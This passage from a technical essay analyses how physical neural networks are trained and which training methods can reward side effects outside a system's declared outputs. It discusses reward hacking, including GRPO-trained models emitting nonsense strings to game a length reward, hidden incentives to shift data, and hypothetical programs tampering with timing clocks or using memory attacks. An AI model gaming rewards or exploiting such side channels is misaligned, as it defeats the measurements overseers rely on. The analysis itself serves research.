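2. **Error.** A computer compares the final measured output with the correct answer and calculates g_y, the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. This is exact for the measured output, because the loss is a formula that the experimenters chose.
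3. **Backward pass.** The computer carries the error back through a differentiable model of the device, f_m. For each layer it calculates g_θ = (∂f_m/∂θ)ᵀ g_y for the settings and g_x = (∂f_m/∂x)ᵀ g_y to pass to the layer before. It evaluates both derivatives at the inputs that the real layer received.
4. **Update.** The computer moves the settings a small step against the average gradient: θ → θ − ηg_θ, where η is the step size.

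For the crystal and the transistor circuit, the model f_m was an ordinary neural network fitted to recorded pairs of inputs and outputs. A linear model was enough for the plate. Typical errors in each output component were 1–2% for the crystal, 5–10% for the transistor circuit and about 1% for the plate. The method tolerates such errors because the estimated gradient only has to point within 90° of the true gradient.

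Wright and colleagues also tried training entirely in simulation, using the model for both the forward and backward passes, and then loaded the resulting settings onto the optical device. Accuracy on the vowels reached only about 40%, even though the simulation included a detailed model of the device's noise.

Small modelling errors did so much damage because they compound. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, illustrates this with a "real" function, 2x^1.1, and a model of it, 2.01x^1.1. The model is wrong by about 0.5% after one application, 3% after five and 30% after 20. The error also grows during training, because each update starts from settings produced by earlier, slightly wrong updates. Running the forward pass on the device corrects the output at every layer and every training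 step.

Neuromorphic engineers had already used a similar method, called in-the-loop training, on BrainScaleS, a silicon wafer of analogue circuits that imitate spiking neurons. They first trained a network in software to recognise five handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) reports that accuracy was 97% in software, fell to about 72% on the wafer, and recovered to about 95% after further training with the wafer in the loop. This took 40 iterations, as *Pattern representation and recognition with accelerated analog neuromorphic systems* (2017) reports, and changed the weights only slightly.

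### What the backward model leaves out

The split between device and model determines which physical effects training can use. Suppose that a device's output is y = θ₁ + cθ₂, where c is a small leakage that differs from chip to chip, and that the model omits the leakage, so f_m = θ₁. With a target t and a loss of (y − t)², physics-aware training computes a gradient of 2(y − t) for θ₁ and zero for θ₂. Because the measured output includes the leakage, training compensates for it by moving θ₁ to t − cθ₂, but it never adjusts θ₂ to exploit it. If the model included the leakage, the gradient for θ₂ would be 2c(y − t), and training would use θ₂ as a second control.

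So the method uses the effects in its backward model and compensates for the rest. Wright and colleagues describe something similar in real devices. They observe, but do not prove, that where the model is wrong, the updates seem to average out to roughly zero, so the unmodelled physics affects training much as noise would.

Compensation still makes the settings specific to one device. If someone copies both settings from the example to a chip whose leakage is c′, the output will be wrong by (c′ − c)θ₂. Trained settings can therefore fail on other hardware even though training never rewarded exploiting a quirk, so device-dependence alone is weak evidence of exploitation.

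The backward model can also capture physical effects that nobody understands, because a network fitted to recordings picks up any repeatable effect of the settings on the output. Suppose Layzell had fitted such a model to his transistors in a room full of PCs. Radio interference that fluctuated at random would have looked like noise. But if one setting reliably increased the average amplitude of the output by letting in more interference, the model could have learned that relationship and training could have used it.

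Engineers sometimes deliberately include a hardware imperfection in the model. *Wireless Physical Neural Networks (WPNNs)* (2026), a numerical study, uses the distortion of radio amplifiers as the nonlinear step that neural networks need. Adding relays improved image classification with these amplifiers but not with perfectly linear ones. Accuracy dropped sharply when the model of the distortion was wrong.

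A poor backward model can cancel most of the benefit of measuring the real output. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Physical neural networks using sharpness-aware training*, simulated a mesh of optical interferometers with random manufacturing errors. A network trained entirely on an error-free model had 68.6% accuracy on MNIST when the errors were added. Physics-aware training, which included the errors in the forward pass but not in the backward model, reached only 70.2%. A variant that also learned a correction to the model reached 94.6%, but took more than three times as long.

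### Measuring the gradient on the device itself

Other methods use no model and obtain the gradient by perturbing the hardware. The best evidence on what this changes comes from a device that researchers have trained in three ways. It is a tiny patch of silicon surrounded by eight electrodes. The silicon contains boron atoms, which form a disordered network that nobody designed. Electrons hop from atom to atom, so the current at the output electrode depends in a complicated way on the voltages at the other seven. Some of those voltages carry the data, and the rest are trainable.

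Researchers first trained such devices with a genetic algorithm that tried out voltages on the chip. *Dopant Network Processing Units* (2020) describes later work that trained a neural network on several million measurements to predict the device's output current, with a typical error of 0.35% of the current's range. Backpropagation through this fixed network then found voltages to apply to the real device. One device separated points in a disc from points in a surrounding ring with 77% accuracy. A five-node network, in which the same device served as each node in turn, reached 94%. The voltages found in simulation worked well on the real device, probably because the model was accurate and the five-node network had only three layers.

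Boon, Cassola and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient descent in materia through homodyne gradient extraction*, removed the model. They add a small sine wave, α_m sin(2πf_m t + φ_m), to every control voltage w_m at once, using a different frequency f_m for each. The output current h then contains a ripple at each frequency. To isolate one ripple, they multiply the output by a reference wave of the same frequency and filter out everything that still varies. Dividing the ripple's size by α_m gives an estimate of ∂h/∂w_m. They multiply this by the derivative of the loss with respect to the current, which they calculate from a formula, to get the gradient. The estimates varied about 100 times less than those from comparing the output before and after a step in voltage, because these devices are noisiest at low frequencies.

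A derivative measured in this way includes every route by which a voltage affects the current within the measurement time, even routes nobody has thought of. In the leakage example, the measurement would give the slope c for θ₂, and training would use it. Momeni and colleagues make the same distinction when comparing methods, noting that training through a digital model can update only the physical parameters that the model simulates, while perturbation and evolution can update every parameter that the experimenter can control. *Multiplexed gradient descent* (2023) describes a method that correlates each perturbation with changes in the total cost, so it doesn't need a formula for how the output affects the score either.

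Perturbation methods can miss effects that evolution can find. An effect that builds up slowly, such as the warming of a chip, would hardly respond to a fast sine wave. The perturbations must also be small, because large ones bias the gradient estimate when the device is nonlinear. They therefore measure only the local slope and would miss an improvement that requires a large change in the parameters, which a mutation could find by chance. Perturbation methods also usually slow down as the number of parameters grows.

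This work remains small-scale. Momeni and colleagues want a training method that needs no model of the device, takes less time and energy than training an ordinary network, and copes with noise, drift and differences between copies of the device. They conclude that no known method fully achieves even one of these aims. Later work has added options but has not resolved the problem. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) reports that training each layer on its own score, with no backward pass, matched backpropagation on real memristors. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) proposes training a device's design at "the lowest possible level of physical abstraction", which would give training access to far more physics than a handful of control voltages does.

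### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, named the resulting dependence on hardware "mortal computation". On ordinary computers, the same weights run on any copy of the machine, so the knowledge in them outlives each machine and is in that sense immortal. A computation is mortal if its weights are useful only on the particular device that learned them. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton as saying that "it dies with the hardware". *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains this as a trade-off for efficiency. Analogue hardware saves energy by using its own physics to compute, but manufacturing makes every copy slightly different, and learning adapts the network to the copy it runs on.

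Published figures for the loss of accuracy vary widely. *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) describes software-trained weights copied into analogue circuits whose transistors differed by random amounts. With a mismatch of 1.3 millivolts, accuracy was 93.3%. At 5 millivolts, which represents smaller transistors, the median accuracy of ten circuits was 76.7% and the worst was 53%. Further training on the four worst circuits, using gradients from each circuit itself, raised their accuracy from 53–63% to 88–96%.

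Xu and colleagues trained a model in simulation for a chip that computes with microrings, tiny loops of silicon that pass or divert light. They calibrated one ring and assumed that all the others were identical to it. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 98% to 80% when the model ran on the real chip, and to as low as 17% when they varied the chip's temperature between 21 and 23 °C.

Xu and colleagues used a simulated interferometer mesh to measure how well settings trained with the hardware in the loop transfer to another device. The settings that scored 94.6% on their own mesh scored 58.6% on others of the same design with different random errors. They then changed what training minimised, from the loss L to approximately L + α‖∂L/∂θ‖. The extra term penalises settings at which a small change would raise the loss steeply. Settings trained this way, again with the hardware in the loop, scored 97.1%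 on their own mesh and 95.2% on the others.

Training on a device does not always make weights harder to transfer to another device. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that networks trained in software lost a lot of accuracy when their weights were transferred to another memristor chip, while networks trained on a chip lost less than 2%. A likely reason is that on-chip training had favoured weights that tolerate small errors, because a memristor never takes exactly the programmed value.

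Thompson's remedy of scoring each circuit on several chips works here too. *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework* (2026) found that training across several sets of devices gave better results on an unseen set than training on one set and transferring directly. The benefit levelled off once the training sets covered enough of the variation. Designers can therefore partly control how much a trained network depends on particular devices by choosing what to reward.

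### Evolution or measurement?

The boron devices give the most direct answer, because the type of hardware stays the same while the training method changes. A genetic algorithm, backpropagation through a fitted model and gradients measured on the device can all find useful voltages for a disordered patch of silicon. The results can also be specific to one device. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) describes training that also chooses which electrodes receive which signals, and reports that two such devices ended up with different preferred arrangements. Training can therefore use physics that nobody designed without relying on evolution, although it still requires physical measurements at some point, whether to obtain scores, to obtain derivatives or to fit a model.

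Gradient training can miss unplanned physics even when the score is measured on a real device. Physics-aware training takes its loss from the device but computes gradients with a model, so it does not reward settings for using an effect the model omits. An evolutionary algorithm scoring the same device would keep any setting that helped. The gradient-trained, physically measured quadrant of the table therefore contains two cases. Training with measured derivatives can reward unplanned physics much as evolution does, within the limits of speed and step size, while training with modelled derivatives rewards only effects the model includes.

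Wright and colleagues report nothing as strange as Layzell's radio, but a radio would have helped little with their tasks. A stray signal from a PC carries no information about which vowel someone spoke, so picking it up cannot improve the loss. Layzell wanted an oscillation, which a stray signal could supply. His circuits also evolved by opening and closing switches, and an on/off switch has no gradient to follow. A fairer test would repeat his oscillator task with continuously adjustable parts, gradients measured on the hardware, and the PCs left running.

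## Which side effects each training method can reward

In the physical devices, training could exploit only effects that reached the gradient through a measurement or a model. The same is true of a neural network on a digital computer, and basic calculus shows which effects reach the gradient under each training method.

### Two routes from parameters to score

Suppose a system has parameters θ, such as the weights of a network, and produces an output y at random, with probability π_θ(y). Running the system also has a physical effect s that nobody declared as an output, such as the heat it gives off. This effect depends on the parameters, so s = h(θ). Someone then measures a score R(y, s). The average score is

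J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R(y, h(θ)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. The parameters appear in it twice, once in the probabilities and once inside the score, so by the product rule the gradient ∇J (the list of derivatives of J with respect to each parameter) has two parts. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, both can be written as averages over outputs, with E standing for "average":

∇J = E[R ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[(∂R/∂s) ∇h(θ)].

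The left-hand part, the *output term*, measures how the average score changes when the output probabilities change and the side effect stays fixed, and the right-hand part, the *side-effect term*, measures how it changes when the side effect changes and the probabilities stay fixed. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general formula, which holds whenever the parameters affect both the probabilities and the quantity inside the average.

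A training method can reward a side effect of this kind only if its updates respond to the side-effect term.

### What policy gradient leaves out

A policy gradient method samples an output, measures the score and multiplies it by ∇log π_θ(y). On average, this gives only the output term.

The standard derivation drops the side-effect term by assumption. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the environment's response to actions strongly affects what happens to the system, but the formula for that response does not contain the policy's parameters, θ, so it disappears when we differentiate. The proof in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the reward the same way. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explicitly assumes that only the policy depends on the parameters and that everything else is constant. This assumption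 is usually good, and it lets a program learn a game without a model of how the game works. It fails when the parameters affect the score by a route that bypasses the outputs.

The software applies the assumption even when it is false. Schulman and colleagues' method treats each sampled score as a fixed number, and *DiCE* (2018) points out that this removes the score's dependence on θ. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) notes that the estimator can be extended to scores that depend on θ directly. But the extension needs the derivative of h, and researchers don't have a formula to differentiate if they haven't noticed the effect.

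### A worked example

Suppose a system produces the output its designer wants, y = 1, with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and y = 0 otherwise. A second parameter, φ, affects only a side effect, s = φ, and not the output. The measured score is y + 0.5φ. For example, φ could be a setting that makes the chip draw a little more power, which raises the reading on a badly shielded meter.

The average score is σ(θ) + 0.5φ. At θ = 0, the slope of σ is 0.25, so the true gradient with respect to (θ, φ) is (0.25, 0.5). A small increase in φ raises the score twice as much as an equal increase in θ.

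Policy gradient multiplies the derivatives of log π by each sample's score. The derivative with respect to θ is 0.5 when y = 1 and −0.5 when y = 0. If φ is currently 0, the two outcomes score 1 and 0, so they contribute 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. The derivative with respect to φ is zero for every sample because φ does not appear in the output probabilities. The average update is therefore proportional to (0.25, 0), and training never moves φ.

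The side effect still enters the measured score, but only as noise. If φ were 2, the scores would be 2 and 1, and the contributions to the θ component would be 1 and −0.5, which again average 0.25. A bonus that is the same for every output cancels out because the output probabilities always add up to 1.

Evolution strategies treat both parameters alike. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used to train simulated robots and game-playing networks, the method draws random vectors ε_1, …, ε_n from a normal distribution, measures the score F_i at the parameters plus δε_i, and estimates the gradient as

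(1/nδ) Σ F_i ε_i,

where δ sets the size of the perturbations. Perturbations that raise φ tend to come with higher scores, so the estimate includes them. Its average φ component is exactly 0.5, and its θ component is close to 0.25 when δ is small. ES thus recovers the full gradient, without a formula for either the output probabilities or the side effect.

A genetic algorithm with small mutations does much the same, though it uses only the ranking of the candidates. By Whitelam's result, its expected step points along the gradient if each candidate's score averages many outputs. That direction is about (0.45, 0.89) when scaled to length 1.

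With backpropagation, the designer instead writes a loss, such as −σ(θ), and the computer differentiates it. No declared operation connects φ to this loss, so the direction of improvement is (0.25, 0). The meter reading does not enter the calculation, even as noise.

### Side effects caused by the output

The result for policy gradient changes if the output itself causes the side effect. If the rewarded output also disturbs the meter, the score becomes y + 0.5y, which is either 1.5 or 0. The policy gradient for θ then averages 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.375, instead of 0.25 without the disturbance. This is the true gradient, so policy gradient rewards the side effect in full.

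Rewarding a side effect can also make a system prefer one correct output to another. Suppose outputs A and B are equally correct and start out equally likely. Each earns a reward of 1, but B also triggers a side effect that adds 0.5 to the reward. If B has probability σ(θ), the gradient of the expected reward at θ = 0 is 0.25 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.125, so training shifts the system towards B only because of the side effect.

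| Method | Parameter sets the side effect: score y + 0.5φ | Output causes the side effect: score y + 0.5y |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation on a calculated loss | (0.25, 0) | 0.25 |
| Policy gradient | (0.25, 0) | 0.375 |
| ES with small perturbations | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.375 |
| Outer-loop selection | Keeps candidates with a high total score, including those with a high φ | Keeps candidates with a high total score, including those that cause the side effect often |

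Policy gradient can directly strengthen side effects of what a network outputs, but not side effects of its internal computation. If a network writes programs, and one scores well because it tampers with the clock that times it, policy gradient strengthens the tendency to write such programs. It would not directly strengthen a useful radio signal that the network's weights happened to make the processor give off.

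The boundary is less clear for language models, which generate text one piece at a time and read each piece before choosing the next. An early word changes the later computation and any heat, timing or memory traffic it produces. If those effects raised the measured score, policy gradient would reinforce the early word. It would still not account for the direct effect of the weights on the hardware, but it could reward effects that a model causes indirectly, by using its text to steer its later computation.

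### When a parameter affects both

In the worked example, φ controls only the side effect. A real weight usually influences many things, so training can change a side effect by accident while improving the outputs. Policy gradient does not account for whether that change raises or lowers the score.

If a single parameter θ sets s = −θ and the score is again y + 0.5s, the average score is σ(θ) − 0.5θ. Its true slope at θ = 0 is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Policy gradient leaves out the side effect and computes +0.25, so it keeps raising θ, which improves the output even as the growing harm from the side effect lowers the measured score. ES would lower θ, which would raise the measured score but give the designer less of what they wanted.

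Researchers have studied the same mathematics in *performative* systems, which change the world in which they are scored. A recommender system, for example, changes its users' tastes and then makes recommendations to the changed users. *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes repeated gradient descent, in which the learner repeatedly collects data under its current parameters and takes a gradient step as if the data would stay the same. The gradient leaves out the model's influence on the data, just as policy gradient leaves out h.

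*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended this to environments whose rewards and dynamics depend on the policy as a whole. It proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a *stable* policy, one that is the best for the environment it creates. A stable policy need not be the best overall, because another policy might create a better environment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) introduced a method for finding the best policy overall, which compares measured values at slightly different policies, much as ES does. The proof that it reaches this policy requires the environment to respond smoothly and not too strongly.

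This supports the split between the two terms, since researchers with no interest in stray physics arrived at it independently. It also shows that gradient methods can optimize for the indirect effect if someone adds that term. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) estimates the usual gradient and the indirect effect separately, then combines them. The method's designers had to know that the data would shift and choose a statistical description of the shift.

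### How far evolution strategies can reach

ES estimates the gradient of the average score over a cloud of perturbed parameters, a slightly different objective from the original. In the worked example, a large perturbation size, δ = 1, lowers the θ component from 0.25 to about 0.21 because the cloud covers parts of the curve where σ is flatter. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) showed in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that this averaging leads ES towards parameters that still work after small changes. The networks they trained with ES to make a simulated humanoid walk withstood random changes to their weights much better than networks trained by policy gradient. ES would therefore give little reward to a side effect that required finely tuned weights, even if the side effect raised the score a lot at one exact setting.

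On the other hand, averaging helps with effects that switch on suddenly. Suppose the side effect adds 0.5 to the score only when φ exceeds 1, as a memory bit might flip only after enough rapid reads. At φ = 0 the slope is zero, so even the full gradient would leave φ unchanged. With δ = 1, some perturbations cross the threshold and earn the bonus, and ES estimates a slope of about 0.12. With δ = 0.1, crossing would take a random draw ten standard deviations from the mean, so the estimate is effectively zero. The two-term formula assumes that h is smooth, so for abrupt effects the size of the perturbations matters as much as the choice of method.

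Random perturbations can train even large networks. Whitelam finds that the computation this search needs, relative to gradient descent, depends on how many directions of the loss curve steeply, and in neural networks relatively few do. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies (ES) to train from scratch a language model that uses only integers, with up to 1,048,576 perturbed copies per update. They also proved that for a broad class of scores, the ES update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters d grows, as long as the perturbations shrink faster than 1/√d. ES has also trained networks that use floating-point rounding error in place of the usual nonlinear step.

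A training method that can reward an exploit will not necessarily find it. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with seven billion parameters to answer questions briefly. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. They compared ES with GRPO, a policy gradient method that judges each response against others to the same question. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Models trained with ES had no such penalty and reached similar rewards without producing nonsense.

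This exploit worked through the outputs, so both methods could reward it, but only the policy gradient method found it. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that a nonsense answer can turn up by chance when a model samples words one at a time, whereas the weights near a hacked solution usually don't score well as a group. Their experiment tested one model on one simple task, and it provides little evidence about side effects that bypass the outputs, which only ES could reward directly.

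### Selection around a training run

Outer-loop selection responds to both terms of the gradient because developers compare total scores. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, tried a small grid of learning rates and penalties for each reinforcement-learning run on an arithmetic task and kept the combination that performed best. Developers choose architectures and saved checkpoints in a similar way.

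Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the clearest demonstration that this can change what a system learns, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They studied learners that can improve their future scores by changing the data they will meet later. They call an incentive to do this *hidden* if the training method does not lead the learner to act on it, and *revealed* if it does. The side effects in their experiments are changes in a simulated environment rather than stray physical effects, but the inner training method misses them for the same reason.

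In one test, a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting now earns 1/2 more than cooperating, whatever the previous move was. But a learner that always defects gets −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues trained learners with a single parameter, which set the probability of defecting. They used REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, and counted only the current round's reward. Training on immediate reward alone should lead to defection, and these learners almost always defected.

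Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of outer-loop selection that runs many learners in parallel. Every T training steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly alters the learning rates. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often came to cooperate, even though the reward and the inner training method stayed the same.

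Their other test used ordinary supervised learning. The learner had to predict two random numbers, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number removed all variation from the first number at the next step, making the first number trivial to predict. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training networks with backpropagation, learned to predict zero. When it ran inside population-based training, the learners often gave up accuracy on the second number to make the next step easier.

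Cooperation appeared even at T = 1, when selection followed every step and compared only the latest rewards. It therefore can't be explained only by selection rewarding results over a longer period than the inner training does. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and is now receiving the benefit. A learner that switches to defecting earns 1/2 once and may get copied, but if it keeps defecting it earns −1/2 from then on, less than the 0 that steady cooperators earn.

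To separate the two explanations, they ran a control for each. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the total reward over T steps by policy gradient, cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. This confirms that a longer period can be enough to produce cooperation. To test the correlation, they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner settled on cooperating most of the time. This happened only when they started it with a favourable initial state and one artificial memory of defection, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but gives little indication of how common it is.

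Moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step largely removed the effect, because each learner's cooperation then benefited whichever learner came next. Cooperation fell to near its level without selection, although it still reached 20% with 10 learners and T = 1. The same principle applies to hardware. If one candidate warms or alters a machine and a different candidate runs there next, selection is less likely to favour the one that caused the change.

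In a more realistic test, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who liked the articles they saw became more likely to return. The recommender was a small neural network trained to predict clicks, and selection acted on 20 copies of it every ten steps. Over 20 trials, selection made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%; below that, there was less change with selection than with ordinary training. Moving the learners between environments did not help here, probably because the environments had become too different.

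These are toy experiments, designed so that any revealed incentive would be easy to act on. Population-based training also selects far more strongly than a developer who picks the best of a few finished models, because it copies weights many times during a run. Choosing one of 1,000 checkpoints supplies at most about 10 bits of information, which is enough to favour a side effect that some candidates already have but far too little to build a mechanism as elaborate as Layzell's radio from scratch. Whitelam's analysis supports this, since progress per round of selection grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. But selection by people adds up over many projects, as developers copy successful designs and settings from one another.

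### What backpropagation can still pick up

Backpropagation follows declared operations, which may contain mistakes. Some physics simulators are *differentiable*, meaning a program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the simulated result. Suppose such a simulator wrongly gives a robot extra energy whenever its foot sinks slightly into the floor. The error is part of the declared calculation, so backpropagation will train the robot to sink its foot deeper. Backpropagation can exploit this kind of bug more efficiently than trial and error because it computes the direction of improvement directly.

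Backpropagation would compensate for hardware errors in a faulty processor, much as physics-aware training compensates for effects missing from its model. But it would not push the weights towards making the fault larger or more useful, because it computes the derivative as if the processor worked correctly.

Finally, a language model could learn how memory attacks work from its training text, because predicting that text lowers the loss, and later use that knowledge in a task where no one had rewarded doing so. If that task used policy gradient with a measured reward, training would start reinforcing the attack after a single success through the model's outputs.

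## Experiments with rounding and underflow in neural networks

Rounding provides an easy way to test the claim that backpropagation follows only the operations a program declares. Networks round their results at almost every step, but most programs leave the rounding out when they calculate derivatives. If rounding errors can perform useful computation, a training method that compares scores should be able to train a network to use them, while ordinary backpropagation should not.

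### How underflow breaks the distributive law

The common 32-bit number format, float32, works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit stores the sign, eight store the exponent and 23 store the fraction. Smaller numbers are spaced more closely, so rounding normally changes a result by no more than about one part in 17 million.

The smallest positive number that float32 can store at full precision is m = 2^−126, or about 1.2 × 10^−38. The next number is only 2^−149 larger, so the gap between 0 and m is about eight million times as wide as the gap just above m. The format can fill the wide gap with less precise numbers called denormals, but some hardware and software switch them off and replace any result smaller than m in magnitude with zero.

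If m is the smallest positive normal float32 number, float32 can store a = 1.5m, b = −m and c = 1/m exactly. By the distributive law, (a + b) × c should equal a × c + b × c. But with denormals off, the sum a + b, which is 0.5m, becomes 0, so the left-hand side is 0. The right-hand side is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is the correct answer.

### A linear network that used underflow

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and normally applies a nonlinear activation function. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this nonlinearity, extra layers add nothing in exact arithmetic, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

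In OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), Jakob Foerster trained a network with no activation functions to recognise MNIST digits. It had 784 inputs, one per pixel, two hidden layers of 512 units, and about 670,000 parameters. The program divided the first layer's results by 2^125 and multiplied the final outputs by 2^125. In exact arithmetic these two operations cancel. In float32, the division makes any result between −0.5 and 0.5 smaller in magnitude than 2^−126, the smallest positive normal number. Nonzero numbers below that size are called denormals, and TensorFlow, the software library Foerster used, kept them off for everything except matrix multiplication, so those small results became zero. The division therefore acted as a threshold that removed weak signals and kept strong ones.

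Backpropagation cannot account for this threshold because it uses 1/2^125 as the derivative of the division everywhere, even where the actual result stays at zero. ES uses the scores, which do depend on the threshold.

The linear network reached 94% accuracy on the training digits and 92% on the test digits when trained with backpropagation. With evolution strategies (ES) and scaled-down activations, it reached over 99% on the training digits and 96.7% on the test digits.

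This is the cleanest comparison of the two methods on a numerical quirk, because the task and the layers stayed the same. But Foerster does not report what ES achieved at the ordinary scale, where there is no threshold, so we can't tell from the figures alone how much of the benefit came from underflow and how much from other advantages of ES. Underflow is still the likely cause, because no training method can make a truly linear network do better than the best linear function. It is also unclear whether the backpropagation run used the scaled-down activations. With them, backpropagation might have beaten 92%, because it updates each layer using the actual outputs of the layer before. It could therefore have trained the later layers on signals that had already passed through the threshold, even though it could not adjust the first layer to make better use of the threshold.

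A more important limit is that Foerster put the network into the underflow range himself. He wanted the network to use underflow, so its use was not an exploit. A network whose activations start at around 1 would have to shrink them by some 38 orders of magnitude before underflow had any effect, then enlarge them again before the output. The intermediate steps would not raise the score, so ES would have no gradient to follow. The experiment shows that ES can reward the use of underflow when activations are already near the underflow range, but it gives no reason to expect ES to find underflow from an ordinary starting point.

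The trained network also depends on whether denormals are switched on. When they are, float32 numbers near zero are 2^−149 apart. Multiplying by 2^125 increases that spacing to 2^−24, or about 0.00000006, which is still too fine to act as a threshold. The same weights would then give an almost perfectly linear network, and much of the extra accuracy would presumably vanish. Thompson's circuits depended on the silicon they evolved on in a similar way, but here every machine with the same setting would behave alike, so the network would learn nothing about its surroundings.

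In principle, a network could compute anything with rounding as its only nonlinearity. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved that for any function of inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network gives the correctly rounded answer for every input the format can store. This holds even for networks with no activation functions. They also proved that programs consisting only of floating-point additions and multiplications, with no loops or branches, can reproduce any floating-point program that takes finite inputs and eventually stops. The proofs construct the weights by hand and do not show whether any training method would find them.

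### An integer language model without activation functions

Foerster later helped apply the idea to language. Sarkar and colleagues used ES to train an integer-only language model that stores each weight as an int8, restricted to whole numbers from −127 to 127. The program clips results outside this range to the nearest limit, so 100 + 100 gives 127. Clipping is nonlinear, and it flattens large values much as the standard activation function tanh does. Sarkar and colleagues relied on it in place of activation functions, citing Foerster's experiment as the inspiration.

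The model predicts text one character at a time. It has six layers, each 256 units wide, and about 4.9 million weights. To train it, Sarkar and colleagues tested pairs of copies with opposite changes to their weights and recorded only which copy in each pair predicted the text better. They moved a weight up or down by one if the evidence from all the pairs was strong enough. This procedure doesn't require a derivative of the clipping, and the model uses only integer arithmetic.

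With about a million perturbed copies per update, the model's test loss fell to 3.40 bits per byte. This is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. A Transformer with the same number of layers and width, trained by backpropagation on the same amount of text per step, reached 3.58. The ES run took about 180 times as many GPU-hours. With only two copies per update, ES did much worse.

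These figures show that ES can train a small language model in arithmetic that is awkward for backpropagation, though it takes a lot of computation. They do not measure what clipping contributed, because the two models differ in architecture, number format and training method. The Transformer also used plain stochastic gradient descent, although developers usually use more elaborate methods. And the integer model has nonlinearities besides clipping. It multiplies some signals by others to control what it remembers, and it divides each layer's input by the input's average size.

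Clipping is also much easier for backpropagation to handle than underflow. It has a simple derivative, 1 inside the range and 0 outside, and a programmer who knows about it can declare it like any other operation. ES adds the ability to train a model in exactly the arithmetic it will use after training. Sarkar and colleagues also converted the main weights of an existing seven-billion-parameter language model to int8. The converted model solved none of the school mathematics problems they tested it on, but it recovered some of this ability after further training with ES.

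### Backpropagation with a derivative for rounding

Developers often use backpropagation to prepare networks for low-precision chips, a practice called quantisation-aware training. Rounding to the nearest whole number is a step function, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. Using its exact derivative would therefore stop training. Developers usually avoid this with the straight-through estimator, which rounds during the forward pass but uses a derivative of 1 during the backward pass, as if there were no rounding.

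Suppose a network has a single weight w, stored as 2.4, and its output is w rounded to the nearest whole number. The target is 3 and the loss is the squared error. The output is 2, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. The straight-through estimator passes this value to w unchanged. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 2.6, which rounds to 3, and the loss falls to zero.

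Like physics-aware training, this method compensates for effects that its backward pass leaves out, but it provides no way to learn how to use them. Here, the backward pass omits the positions of the steps in the rounding function.

Supplying that information makes a large difference. Tom Murphy did so in *GradIEEEnt half decent* (Tom 7, 2023), which reports real experiments although it was written for SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers. He trained networks in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic and allowed only additions and multiplications by constants between layers. One version added 64 to each activation and then subtracted 64. Since 16-bit numbers between 64 and 128 are 1/16 apart, this turns 0.3 into 0.3125. During backpropagation, Murphy gave this step a derivative of 1.

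Another version multiplied each activation by 1 − 1/2048 five hundred times, rounding after each multiplication, and then scaled the result back up. In exact arithmetic, this multiplies the activation by about 1.04. In 16-bit arithmetic, the accumulated rounding errors turn the function's straight-line graph into a zigzag whose slope alternates between two values. Murphy had no formula for the slope, so he computed the function for all 65,536 possible 16-bit patterns, smoothed out the smallest steps, and stored the slopes in a table for backpropagation.

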